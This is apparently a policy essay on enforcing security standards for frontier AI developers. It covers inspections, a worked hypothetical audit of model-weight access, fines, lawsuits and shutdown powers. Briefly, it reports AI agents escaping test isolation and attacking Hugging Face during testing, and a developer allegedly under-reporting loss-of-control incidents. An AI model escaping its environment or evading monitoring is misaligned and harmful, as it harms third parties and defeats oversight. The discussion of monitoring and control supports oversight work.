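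An inspector cannot be everywhere, and a company could move sensitive work to another site or hold the real discussion before a meeting the inspector attends. Years of working beside the same people may also make an inspector reluctant to report them. Moving inspectors between companies would help. Comparing the computing power a company owns with the work it has declared would also help, because a large secret training run would use computing power that the declared work doesn't account for.

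### Does deep access create a new security risk?

Each inspector or auditor who can see a developer's secrets is one more person a spy could bribe or deceive. An audit firm that kept files on several developers would be an especially attractive target, and its staff could carry one client's ideas to another. Outside testers can also put uninvolved people at risk, as the 2026 hacking exercises run by Anthropic's testing partner and the UK AI Security Institute showed.

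But auditors can do much of their work without taking any material away. Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work in the company's offices or on monitored devices, with each person seeing only part of the evidence. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean teams" to examine each other's confidential records. To check who can copy the weights, an auditor needs the access settings and logs, not the weights themselves.

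AAL-3 is harder because the auditors would study the model's inner workings. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system that runs the evaluation inside protected hardware, which hides the model from the evaluator and the test from the developer. It has worked only on small models that are not in commercial use. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove a specific fact about its system without revealing anything else, but it still needs too much computation to be practical at scale.

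The objection is a good reason to delay the deepest audits until these tools improve, but not to refuse an audit of basic security, where a few supervised visitors add little to the risk from the company's own staff. A law should hold auditors and government testers to the same security and containment rules as the developers they examine.

### One claim from submission to finding

Suppose that on 1 March Larkfield's security chief certifies that "only authorised staff can copy the weights" of its newest model, and attaches a list of eight names. An inspector first has to make the claim precise. She and Larkfield agree that "weights" includes backups and earlier versions, that "copy" means moving any part of them off the dedicated machines, and that "authorised" means named on the list with a recorded reason.

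She then reads the access policy and the eight approvals, which are all in order. In May she visits and asks an administrator to display the storage system's current permissions while she watches. The list includes the eight employees and a ninth account, used by the nightly backup program. That account's password is in a shared folder that 14 engineers can open. Three of those engineers are among the eight approved employees, so 19 people can copy the weights, 11 of them without authorisation.

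The logs show that unlisted engineers have used the backup account four times since 1 March. Three times, they repaired damaged files without moving anything off the machines. The fourth time, an engineer copied 300 gigabytes of the weights to a test server. He says in an interview that everyone on his team does this when the approved software is slow.

To test the route without making another copy of the real weights, the inspector has Larkfield place a dummy file beside them. An engineer who is not on the list logs in with the shared password and copies the file to a laptop in four minutes.

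Larkfield gets a chance to correct factual errors before she reports. It shows that the test server was inside the secure network and that the engineer deleted the files the next day, and she verifies both. It also explains that the security chief took his list from a staff database that omits accounts used by programs.

She finds that the claim was false when Larkfield made it. Eleven unauthorised people could copy the weights and one had copied part of them, but she finds no sign that anything left the company or that the security chief meant to deceive her. Larkfield must replace the password, require two approvals for each use of the backup account and search for other accounts like it. When she repeats the dummy test in June, it fails.

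Even then she cannot certify that only authorised staff can copy the weights. One counterexample disproved that claim, but failing to find another does not show that none exists. She can report only that she found no other route with the methods she used, and that her conclusion no longer applies if Larkfield changes its storage system.

### Who could do the checking now

Other American regulators have often lacked the resources for this kind of work. The number of investigators enforcing HIPAA fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and incidents rose. At one point there were 60, one for every 16,000 organisations the law covers. FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, was so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved.

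Compliance checks can also fail because the tools or rules are inadequate. The payment card industry relies partly on automated scanners, but independent tests found that some did not consistently detect known flaws, and merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates. At chemical plants, inspectors had only the decade-old cybersecurity guidance mentioned earlier. Mitch and colleagues could not tell from public data which regime protects best, so their cases are more useful for showing how checks fail than for designing an ideal system.

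A frontier AI regulator would need far fewer people than enforcing HIPAA requires, but they would be much harder to hire because AI developers want the same experts.

#### The United States

The US government's testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld, some of them on unreleased models or versions with reduced safeguards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to give it early access, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. These agreements are voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal standing.

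CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the job after four days when White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director, NIST Chief Raman to Serve* that the head of NIST took over temporarily.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) described the centre as "tiny" and said it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. The centre also relies on private companies for some of its tools, including one from Scale AI that is meant to help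 agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Forty assessments is a respectable number, but it doesn't measure how thorough they were. Testing a model is also different from inspecting a company, and nothing in this record suggests that the centre could yet carry out an investigation like the one at Larkfield. A body that answers informally to the White House would also have trouble convincing people that its findings were free of political influence.

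#### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute is better equipped. Brundage and colleagues say that it has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that it publishes more about its methods and findings than other government evaluators. Its access depends on developers' goodwill, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed.

The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers, but they are too new for it to have built much of a record. In 2025 the European Commission and eight national governments held a joint exercise in testing AI agents, which was useful practice but doesn't show much about whether the office has the staff to inspect a developer. Government evaluators usually publish little about their work, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many evaluations the office has completed or how thorough they were. The EU's Code of Practice shifts part of the work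 to private evaluators by requiring signatories to obtain independent evaluations if they can find someone qualified.

#### Private auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. There are far more conventional security auditors, but most have less experience with threats specific to AI, such as tampering with a model's training data.

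Evaluators' access was also limited when the paper appeared. Most could use only what an ordinary customer could, and even those with greater access rarely had more than a few weeks. The METR team that investigated OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 saw far more of the company's internal records but was there for only six days.

Suppose a dozen developers each needed ten specialists for six months to complete an AAL-2 audit. That is 60 person-years, or a fifth of what 300 specialists could do in a year. If an AAL-3 audit needed 25 specialists at each company all year, the audits would occupy all 300. These staffing figures are invented, but they fit the paper's judgement that audits at the lower levels could probably cover the industry fairly soon and those at the highest could not. The six companies in the White House accord will recruit their auditors from the same small group that any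 regulator would need.

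## Who would enforce the standards, and with what penalties

An inspection that finds 11 unauthorised people can copy Larkfield's weights achieves little unless someone can make the company fix the problem. Someone has to write the rules, check compliance and punish violations, but one body need not do all three. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared plans from the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that they differed on whether government alone should have the final say.

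### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues, whose RAND study of US security regimes earlier sections have used, describe four ways to organise enforcement.

In the government model, Congress would turn the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into a regulator that sets security requirements, inspects developers and penalises them. The president would appoint a five-member board, with the Senate's consent, to oversee the regulator's major decisions.

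Requiring authorisation for federal use would need no new statute. The White House budget office would tell agencies to use AI only from developers that hold a security authorisation. A team inside FedRAMP, which already approves cloud services for government, would grant the authorisation and could revoke it.

Under industry certification, developers would form a consortium whose committees write standards, accredit auditors and settle disputes. Government officials would attend but not vote. Membership would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's rulings. The harshest penalty would be losing certification and having the reasons made public.

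Under self-regulation with government help, there is no common standard to enforce. Agencies would share intelligence about attackers, let developers use government penetration testing and staff vetting, and help write voluntary standards.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
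| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Some of these ratings follow almost directly from the definitions, since a voluntary scheme will rarely achieve high compliance. The rating for the burden of certification is less certain, because Mitch and colleagues call that burden moderate in a more detailed comparison.

Developers can leave a voluntary scheme if it asks for too much, so both the consortium and the federal buyer have a reason to ask for less. But a government regulator may not have the expertise to keep its rules current, and companies that had no part in writing the rules may do only what the checklist requires. An industry body might also know better which safeguards give the most protection for the money. These are good reasons to involve the industry in writing the rules, but not to let it decide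 whom to punish.

### How the power industry's rules became law

The Energy Policy Act of 2005, passed two years after the US grid's largest blackout, made the electricity industry's voluntary reliability rules enforceable. It let the industry's own standards body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), penalise companies that broke them.

Power companies still draft the standards through NERC, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission makes them binding by approving them. Mitch and colleagues call this a hybrid regime. They note that industry-led enforcement in electricity and payment cards has depended on powers authorised by government, which a frontier AI consortium would lack.

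A drawback of the drafting arrangement is that the resulting cybersecurity standards omitted some recommended practices, as an earlier section described. Enforcement also came 40 years after the 1965 blackout that prompted the voluntary rules, although utilities had more reason to want it than AI developers do. When one AI developer suffers a breach, its rivals may gain customers. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and the head of Google DeepMind all proposed new federal arrangements in the summer of 2026.

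### Four proposals from 2026

#### Americans for Responsible Innovation

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and revise them regularly. Industry would give advice, but government would have the final say at every stage. The regulator could require more than any company currently does, and no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety.

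Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would do all the checking at first. They would include a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Accredited private verifiers might later help judge whether a company follows its framework, but only officials could judge whether the framework is good enough. Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator controls. Only the government could impose penalties, and ARI does not propose how large they should be. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

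#### Hassabis

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices US stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine brokers or expel them from the business, all under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the new body's funding so that it can afford top researchers and large-scale testing. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

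Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis doesn't say who would fine a developer, or for what. He would also only "encourage" developers to maintain strong cybersecurity, so a company with badly protected weights could pass if its model did well in the tests. The plan would need a binding security rule to amount to a minimum standard for companies.

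Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework proposes that Congress set the main duties and an agency keep the detailed guidance current. Each developer would write its own safety framework and would have to certify every year that it had followed it. The developer would also hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it.

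The agency could seek fines that rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Anthropic leaves legislators to decide whether the agency could impose stronger remedies itself or would have to ask a court. Legislators could also allow the agency to act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of the danger. That would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but it would leave the agency unable to act if the company and its evaluator had both overlooked something.

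Anthropic would require every covered developer to maintain a security programme, but failure to maintain one is not among its examples of conduct that should attract civil penalties or among the listed violations. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive wants an agency that could block releases from its first day, but the company's framework would let policymakers begin with a lighter approach.

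#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress pass a national law that builds on the statutes of California, New York and Illinois and overrides state laws on the same risks. Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year. Once the government's testing centre, then called CAISI, had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release.

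The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If the centre missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a government could in effect remove the requirement by underfunding the centre. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded. OpenAI also calls for "enforceable consequences" when companies break the rules, but does not say who would impose them or how large they would be.

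| Proposal | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Federal regulator | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Government only |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | The same body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Not stated, though failing models would eventually lose the US market |
| Anthropic | Congress and an agency, with each developer writing its own framework | Independent evaluators, whose work the agency reviews | The agency, directly or through a court |
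| OpenAI | Congress, building on state laws | Private auditors and the government testing centre | Not stated |

Three of these plans come from companies they would regulate, or from the head of one, including the two that are vaguest about penalties. Hassabis is right about money, though. The US testing centre is tiny, and civil service pay will not attract many people whom frontier developers want to hire. But the industry can pay for a regulator without controlling it. Congress could charge developers a levy and give the proceeds to a public body that can set its own salaries. Developers could draft technical standards, as power companies do, as long as officials could strengthen a weak draft without the developers' consent.

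### Sanctions short of a shutdown

#### Corrective plans and publicity

Regulators in the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied seldom punish a first offence. They usually set the company a deadline to fix the problem and reserve penalties for serious, repeated or wilful violations. For frontier AI, the researchers suggest allowing 30 days to fix a critical security failure and 90 days for a moderate one, with monthly calls to check progress. A company that finished on time would face no further penalty.

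This approach suits Larkfield's shared password, which seems to have been an honest oversight, much better than it suits deliberate neglect. If companies know they can comply after an inspection without penalty, they have little reason to comply before one. A regulator should therefore be able to fine a company immediately for a violation its managers knew about.

Regulators can penalize companies through publicity at little cost. The US health department lists every breach of health data affecting more than 500 people on a web page that critics call the "wall of shame". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts its enforcement actions online. Such lists work best where customers, investors or courts respond to them. For frontier AI, the regulator would have to withhold some details until the company had repaired the flaw, because publishing them earlier would show thieves how to exploit it.

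#### Lost contracts

A government can stop buying from a developer that breaks the rules. If a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue earned 5% of it from federal agencies, losing its authorisation to sell to them for a year would cost it $2.5 billion, more than any fine now available under the laws discussed below. Larkfield would lose no sales if it had no federal customers.

Revoking a company's authorisation can also hurt the government. An agency that has built its work around that company's model may be reluctant to do it, and the company will know this. Agencies could keep the threat credible by making sure they can switch to a second supplier.

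#### Personal liability

Shareholders pay a company's fines, so some laws also penalize individuals. People who deliberately mishandle classified information can go to prison, and US health privacy law has criminal penalties for the worst violations. ARI's and Anthropic's proposals would both require developers to name an officer responsible for the safety framework, though neither specifies a penalty for that officer.

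In a June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct. The complaint concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, not the security of OpenAI's models. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims and reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation.

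Personal liability can backfire if it is too broad. An executive who might go to prison over a safety report has a reason not to read the draft closely. Larkfield's security chief certified something false because his staff database was incomplete, and punishing him as a liar would teach his successors to sign only vague statements. A law could confine personal penalties to people who knew a statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out.

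### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that weighs its options coolly only if

chance of detection × fine > gain from the violation.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue could make an extra $300 million by skipping a required isolation check and releasing a model early. If the regulator has a 25% chance of finding out, the fine must exceed $300 million ÷ 0.25, or $1.2 billion, to make skipping the check unprofitable on average.

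California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The June draft of the federal bill used the same range, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In the European Union, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models for intentional or negligent violations. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mitch and colleagues suggest 2% of revenue as an example of a cap.

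| Maximum fine | Amount for this developer | Equivalent in revenue | Expected fine at 25% detection | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | About 10 minutes | $250,000 | Cannot deter |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | About 32 minutes | $750,000 | Cannot deter |
| RAND's example cap | $1 billion | About 7 days | $250 million | Over 30% |
| European Union | $1.5 billion | About 11 days | $375 million | Over 20% |

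Only the maximum European fine would deter this violation at a 25% chance of detection, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. The two state fines would not deter it even if detection were certain, unless a court found hundreds of separate violations. They are better suited to duties such as publishing a framework, where compliance costs little and a company gains less by refusing. Even then, a company might accept a $1 million fine to avoid disclosing a damaging incident.

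The size of the fine is only one thing that a legislature can change. Raising the chance of detection from 25% to 50% halves the necessary fine, to $600 million. Making the company surrender its gain as well as paying the fine also helps. If F is the fine in millions of dollars, the condition becomes

0.25 × (300 + F) > 300,

so F need only exceed $900 million.

Daily penalties make it expensive to delay fixing a violation. In examples from Mitch and colleagues, fines start at $100,000 for a gap in documentation and $10 million for a systemic security failure, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the failure lasts. At that rate, this developer would reach the 2% cap after 198 days.

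#### Fines and self-reporting

Large fines give companies a reason to hide violations they find. Suppose the developer discovers its own violation and would be fined the full $1.5 billion for reporting it. The expected fine for staying silent is $375 million, because the regulator has only a 25% chance of finding out, so few boards would choose to report.

The regulator can fix this by reducing the penalty for companies that report their own violations. If such a company pays $340 million, reporting costs it less than staying silent, but the violation still costs more than the $300 million it earned. ARI partly does this by protecting developers that correct errors in their own filings in good faith, and by promising never to penalise a company solely for a truthful disclosure. The reduction should not apply to a company that reports itself because it has just heard that inspectors are coming.

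#### Companies with little revenue

Fines based on a percentage of revenue are a weak deterrent for developers funded mainly by investors. Larkfield has revenue of $300 million a year, so 3% is $9 million and the EU's higher alternative of €15 million would apply. Larkfield could skip the safeguard from the earlier example, which costs $40 million a year, pay the maximum fine every year and still save money.

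Basing the fine on spending would help a little. Larkfield spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research, and a fine of 3% of that, $42 million, would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 95%. To deter a company like Larkfield, the regulator would need daily penalties with a higher cap, or the power to restrict what the company does with a model until it fixes the problem.

The formula also assumes that companies break rules on purpose. OpenAI seems to have believed it had fixed the flaw its agents used in early July. A fine might have made it check the repair more carefully, but no fine can make a company act on a danger it has not noticed. This is a reason to put as much effort into inspection and incident reporting as into the size of penalties.

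### Lawsuits and California's case against OpenAI

Governments and victims can sue a developer without a new AI law. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one under public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI.

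The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI allegedly told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) adds that the state accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of the incidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta regards the attack as "entirely foreseeable".

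OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The 2026 incidents at other companies support the second point. But that point appeals to industry custom, a defense Learned Hand rejected in the case of the tugs without radios, though that was a negligence case and California has brought different claims. The court has not yet tested any of the state's allegations.

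The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but the total could depend far more on how the court counts violations than on that figure. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes' revenue for the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. If it found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $500 million.

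California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it operates, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The changes could be the most important part of the case. A judge might order OpenAI to isolate its tests and have someone check the isolation, which would in effect set a minimum standard for one developer. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, it would risk punishment for contempt.

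A court order against OpenAI would be a poor substitute for a general standard, because it would not bind OpenAI's competitors and the judge would have no technical staff to keep it up to date. The suit also came four months after the attack, and a trial could take years. However, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that no current American law would make it publish.

#### Should compliance protect a company from being sued?

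*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from tort claims, meaning civil claims for harm, over their customers' misuse of the models. This protection would give developers a strong incentive to seek certification, which RAND's version of voluntary certification lacks.

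ARI and Anthropic oppose granting companies immunity in exchange for compliance, and would not let compliance create even a presumption against liability. OpenAI opposes "blanket" safe harbours, which leaves room for narrower ones. Immunity is hardest to justify when a certifier wrongly approves a model, because the model's victims would have nobody to sue. ARI would also make private verifiers liable for negligent work once the government relied on their findings.

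Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so on its face it would not have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A legislature adopting this bargain could keep that limit and deny protection to any company that had misled its certifier. It could also let courts treat certification as evidence, but not conclusive proof, that a company took care.

### Developers beyond a regulator's reach

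Fines and court orders are hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or property in the country. Suppose a company based in a country without a minimum standard sells its model to American customers over the internet. The US regulator could fine the company but might never collect the money.

#### Market access

The regulator could still bar Tarnbeck from selling in the United States. If Tarnbeck makes $80 million a year in profit there and compliance costs $50 million, it has good reason to comply. If it makes only $30 million, it will probably leave. A government with a larger market can impose stricter standards on foreign companies, which is why the European Union can regulate American developers and a small country acting alone often cannot.

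Hassabis relies on the threat of a ban from the US market. His standards body could test every frontier model deployed there, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. A ban is harder to enforce against open-weight models. If Tarnbeck gives its weights away and earns nothing from American users, it loses no revenue from a ban, and the users can run their copies without its help.

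#### Cloud services

Most businesses don't own enough chips to run a frontier model, so they rent them from cloud companies, and a regulator can enforce the standards through those companies. It could forbid them to offer an open-weight model until an approved body has evaluated it. It could also bar them from renting computing power for large training runs to developers that refuse inspection. RAND's federal-use approach already works partly this way, since it focuses on models that agencies access through approved cloud services.

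A determined user could avoid the rule by buying chips or using a foreign cloud. The rule would also burden people with good reasons to use the model, such as the Hugging Face engineers who turned to a Chinese open-weight model while investigating the attack on their company. An exemption for verified security teams would remove some of that burden.

#### Procurement and chips

OpenAI's proposal would ban government systems from using frontier models that lack a recognised safety evaluation. In sensitive settings, agencies would also have to refuse products that rely on such models. This second ban would affect Tarnbeck through companies that build on its model. An American contractor whose software used the model would have to replace it, persuade Tarnbeck to submit to an evaluation or lose the contract. The bans would not affect businesses that never sell to government.

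OpenAI also wants tighter export controls on advanced chips. These limit how much a foreign developer can train, but they give it no reason to improve its safety practices if doing so would not get it the chips. A government could offer export licences to developers that accept inspection and meet the security standard. It would then need inspectors the other country would admit and a way to detect chips being moved elsewhere.

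All these measures work on people who want to sell, buy or rent something. They protect a third party like Hugging Face far less, because a model trained and run entirely abroad can attack an American network even if Americans are barred from using it. Only the government of the country where a developer operates can inspect its test environments or compel it to fix them. OpenAI suggests that democratic countries develop compatible safety rules and use the network of AI safety institutes to build methods for checking them. China would have to join some version of that arrangement for it to cover the strongest open-weight developers, and neither OpenAI nor Hassabis explains how to persuade China to join.

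## The argument for shutting down systems that lack key safety features

A fine gives a developer a reason to fix a dangerous system, but the system keeps running in the meantime. Suppose inspectors discover that nobody monitors the AI agents on the internal network of Larkfield, a hypothetical developer. Daily penalties might lead the company to install monitoring within a month, but the agents would run unmonitored until then, whereas a shutdown order would stop them during that time.

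The strength of the argument for shutting down AI systems that lack key safety features depends on what a shutdown order stops and which features count as key.

### Five ways to shut a system down

| Order | What it prevents | What it leaves untouched | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | A more capable model | Models the company already has | Resume from the last saved copy |
| Stop internal use | Misconduct by agents inside the company | Public use, theft of the weights | Restart the agents |
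| Block a release | Misuse by the public | Internal use, theft | Permit the release |
| Withdraw a released model | Further misuse through the developer's service | Downloaded copies, internal use, theft | Reopen the service, though some customers may have left |
| Delete the weights | All use of the developer's own copies | Copies that other people hold | Train the model again |

A regulator can easily issue an order that doesn't address the danger. Blocking the release of Larkfield's next model would do nothing about its unmonitored agents, which work inside the company. Closing the public service would not protect badly guarded weights, because a thief could still copy them.

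Deletion is the only one of the five options that nobody can easily reverse. Larkfield would lose the $160 million it spent on training, and investigators would lose the model they needed to study. Keeping a single copy on a disconnected machine in a vault would be almost as safe as deletion.

### What makes a feature "key"

On 13 March 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered five reactors to shut down because a faulty calculation may have overstated their pipes' ability to withstand an earthquake. Two weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down, yet the NRC let some reactors of the same make keep running. Senator Gary Hart asked why a hypothetical earthquake had led to a faster shutdown than a real accident.

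The reason, according to the NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart*, was that a single earthquake could break the pipes that cool a reactor and also disable the emergency cooling. The Three Mile Island accident had required several actions in a particular sequence, and the NRC thought a repeat unlikely in the short term. But it later had the other reactors of the same make close temporarily for modifications.

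The same test can work for AI. A safety feature is key if, without it, a single failure could cause severe harm and get past the safeguards meant to limit that harm.

- **Secure weights** are key for any model that could do severe harm, because a thief who copies them also escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and off switch.
- **Monitoring** is key for agents with wide permissions. If nobody sees what they do, nobody knows to stop them. It matters less for a model that only answers questions.
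- **Misuse safeguards** are key for some abilities and not others. If a filter misses a request for help with hacking, the developer may still notice the account and close it. But one complete answer about making a pathogen could be enough.
- **An off switch** is key wherever the other safeguards might fail, because the developer has nothing else to fall back on.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every version of the model that the developer controlled. The shutdown clause did not specify when developers had to do this. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to cut off a customer's training run, according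 to a California Assembly analysis.

### Who wants the power to stop a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aeroplanes. He wants testing to be compulsory and the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards to be "blocked or reversed". This power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. An outside assessment would come first, and the law would include protections against political favouritism. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) quotes him as wanting the government to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way".

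Amodei does not ask for governments to have the power to stop training or delete weights, but he thinks they may need harsher measures, perhaps soon, if the strongest systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes. He also warns against rigid lists of safety requirements, because Anthropic's experience with its own policy suggests that minor items can take up 95% of the compliance effort. This is a reason to define key features by what they do, as the NRC did, rather than list them by name.

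Anthropic is more cautious about restricting models already on the market. Its legislative proposal would let an agency ban a developer from releasing further models until the developer corrected a violation, but the agency could restrict models already in use only "in extreme cases".

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Critics did, including the technologist Arnaud Bertrand, whom the Washington Examiner quotes summarizing Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". But Anthropic's motives do not settle whether the government should have this power, which could also be used against Anthropic. The US government took two of the company's models offline the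 same month.

#### The European power

The European Union already has such a power. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can offer to change their behaviour.

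Under the article, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can require measures to reduce a risk, but a request to withdraw the model need only be "necessary and appropriate". A country copying this law should require stronger evidence for the harsher measure.

#### Critics

AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* rejects government licensing in favor of reputation, lawsuits and industry standards that develop from experience. That approach suits frequent, small harms much better than a catastrophe.

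The digital rights group EFF calls export controls on AI models "uniquely susceptible to abuse", but accepts that real cybersecurity risks may ultimately justify limited regulation.

### The argument step by step

A regulator that wants to shut a system down should be able to defend each of these claims:

1. Without the feature, the risk is unacceptable.
2. The regulator can tell that the feature is missing.
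3. The expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping the system.
4. No milder measure would be enough.
5. The order will work.

#### The risk is unacceptable

A system that lacks a safety feature is not always dangerous. By October 1979 the NRC had found the same calculation error at more than a dozen other reactors but did not close them. In most of them the error affected only some of the piping, so the owners could redo the calculations while the reactors ran. An AI regulator should likewise consider what harm a particular model could do without the feature. If a weak model's weights are stolen, for example, the harm is mostly commercial and falls on its owner.

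Earlier approval should not count for much either. The NRC acknowledged that part of the industry had accepted the faulty method as state of the art when engineers designed the plants. Similarly, a safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's.

#### The regulator can tell

The reactor error took five months to find. In October 1978 the operator of the Beaver Valley plant reported a problem with some pipes, and in December it told the NRC that it had satisfactorily completed the repairs. An NRC inspector kept asking questions, and the cause was identified at a meeting on 8 March 1979. A computer program had added the horizontal and vertical effects of an earthquake so that they could cancel each other out. If the two loads on a pipe were 8 and −6, the program gave a total of 2. An accepted method takes the square root of the sum of the squares, √(8² +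 6²), which is 10.

The NRC could show this error on paper. An AI regulator can similarly check whether weights are secure by comparing the access list with the system's real permissions, check an off switch by watching a drill, and check monitors by planting misconduct for them to catch. But it cannot reliably tell whether a model has hidden aims, for the reasons given in the section on alignment, so the lack of a guarantee that a model has good intentions is a poor basis for a shutdown order.

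Regulators can sometimes justify shutting down a system before they know why it failed. On 4 November 2025 an engine fell off an MD-11 cargo plane during take-off in Louisville, Kentucky, and the crash killed 15 people. Four days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every MD-11 in the country. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025) extended the order to older models with similar engine mountings, bringing the total to 167 US aircraft. The cause was still under investigation, and the FAA called the order an interim action. Similarly, if one of Larkfield's agents escaped a sealed test environment, a regulator could reasonably stop similar tests before anyone understood how it had escaped.

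#### The harm exceeds the cost

The law did not let the NRC consider the economic and social effects of its safety orders, according to the Fort Myers News-Press' *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979). Replacement power cost between $160,000 and $450,000 a day for each of the four reactors that had been running. If each stayed closed until its order ended, between late May and late August, replacement power cost roughly $160 million in total, or $40 million per reactor.

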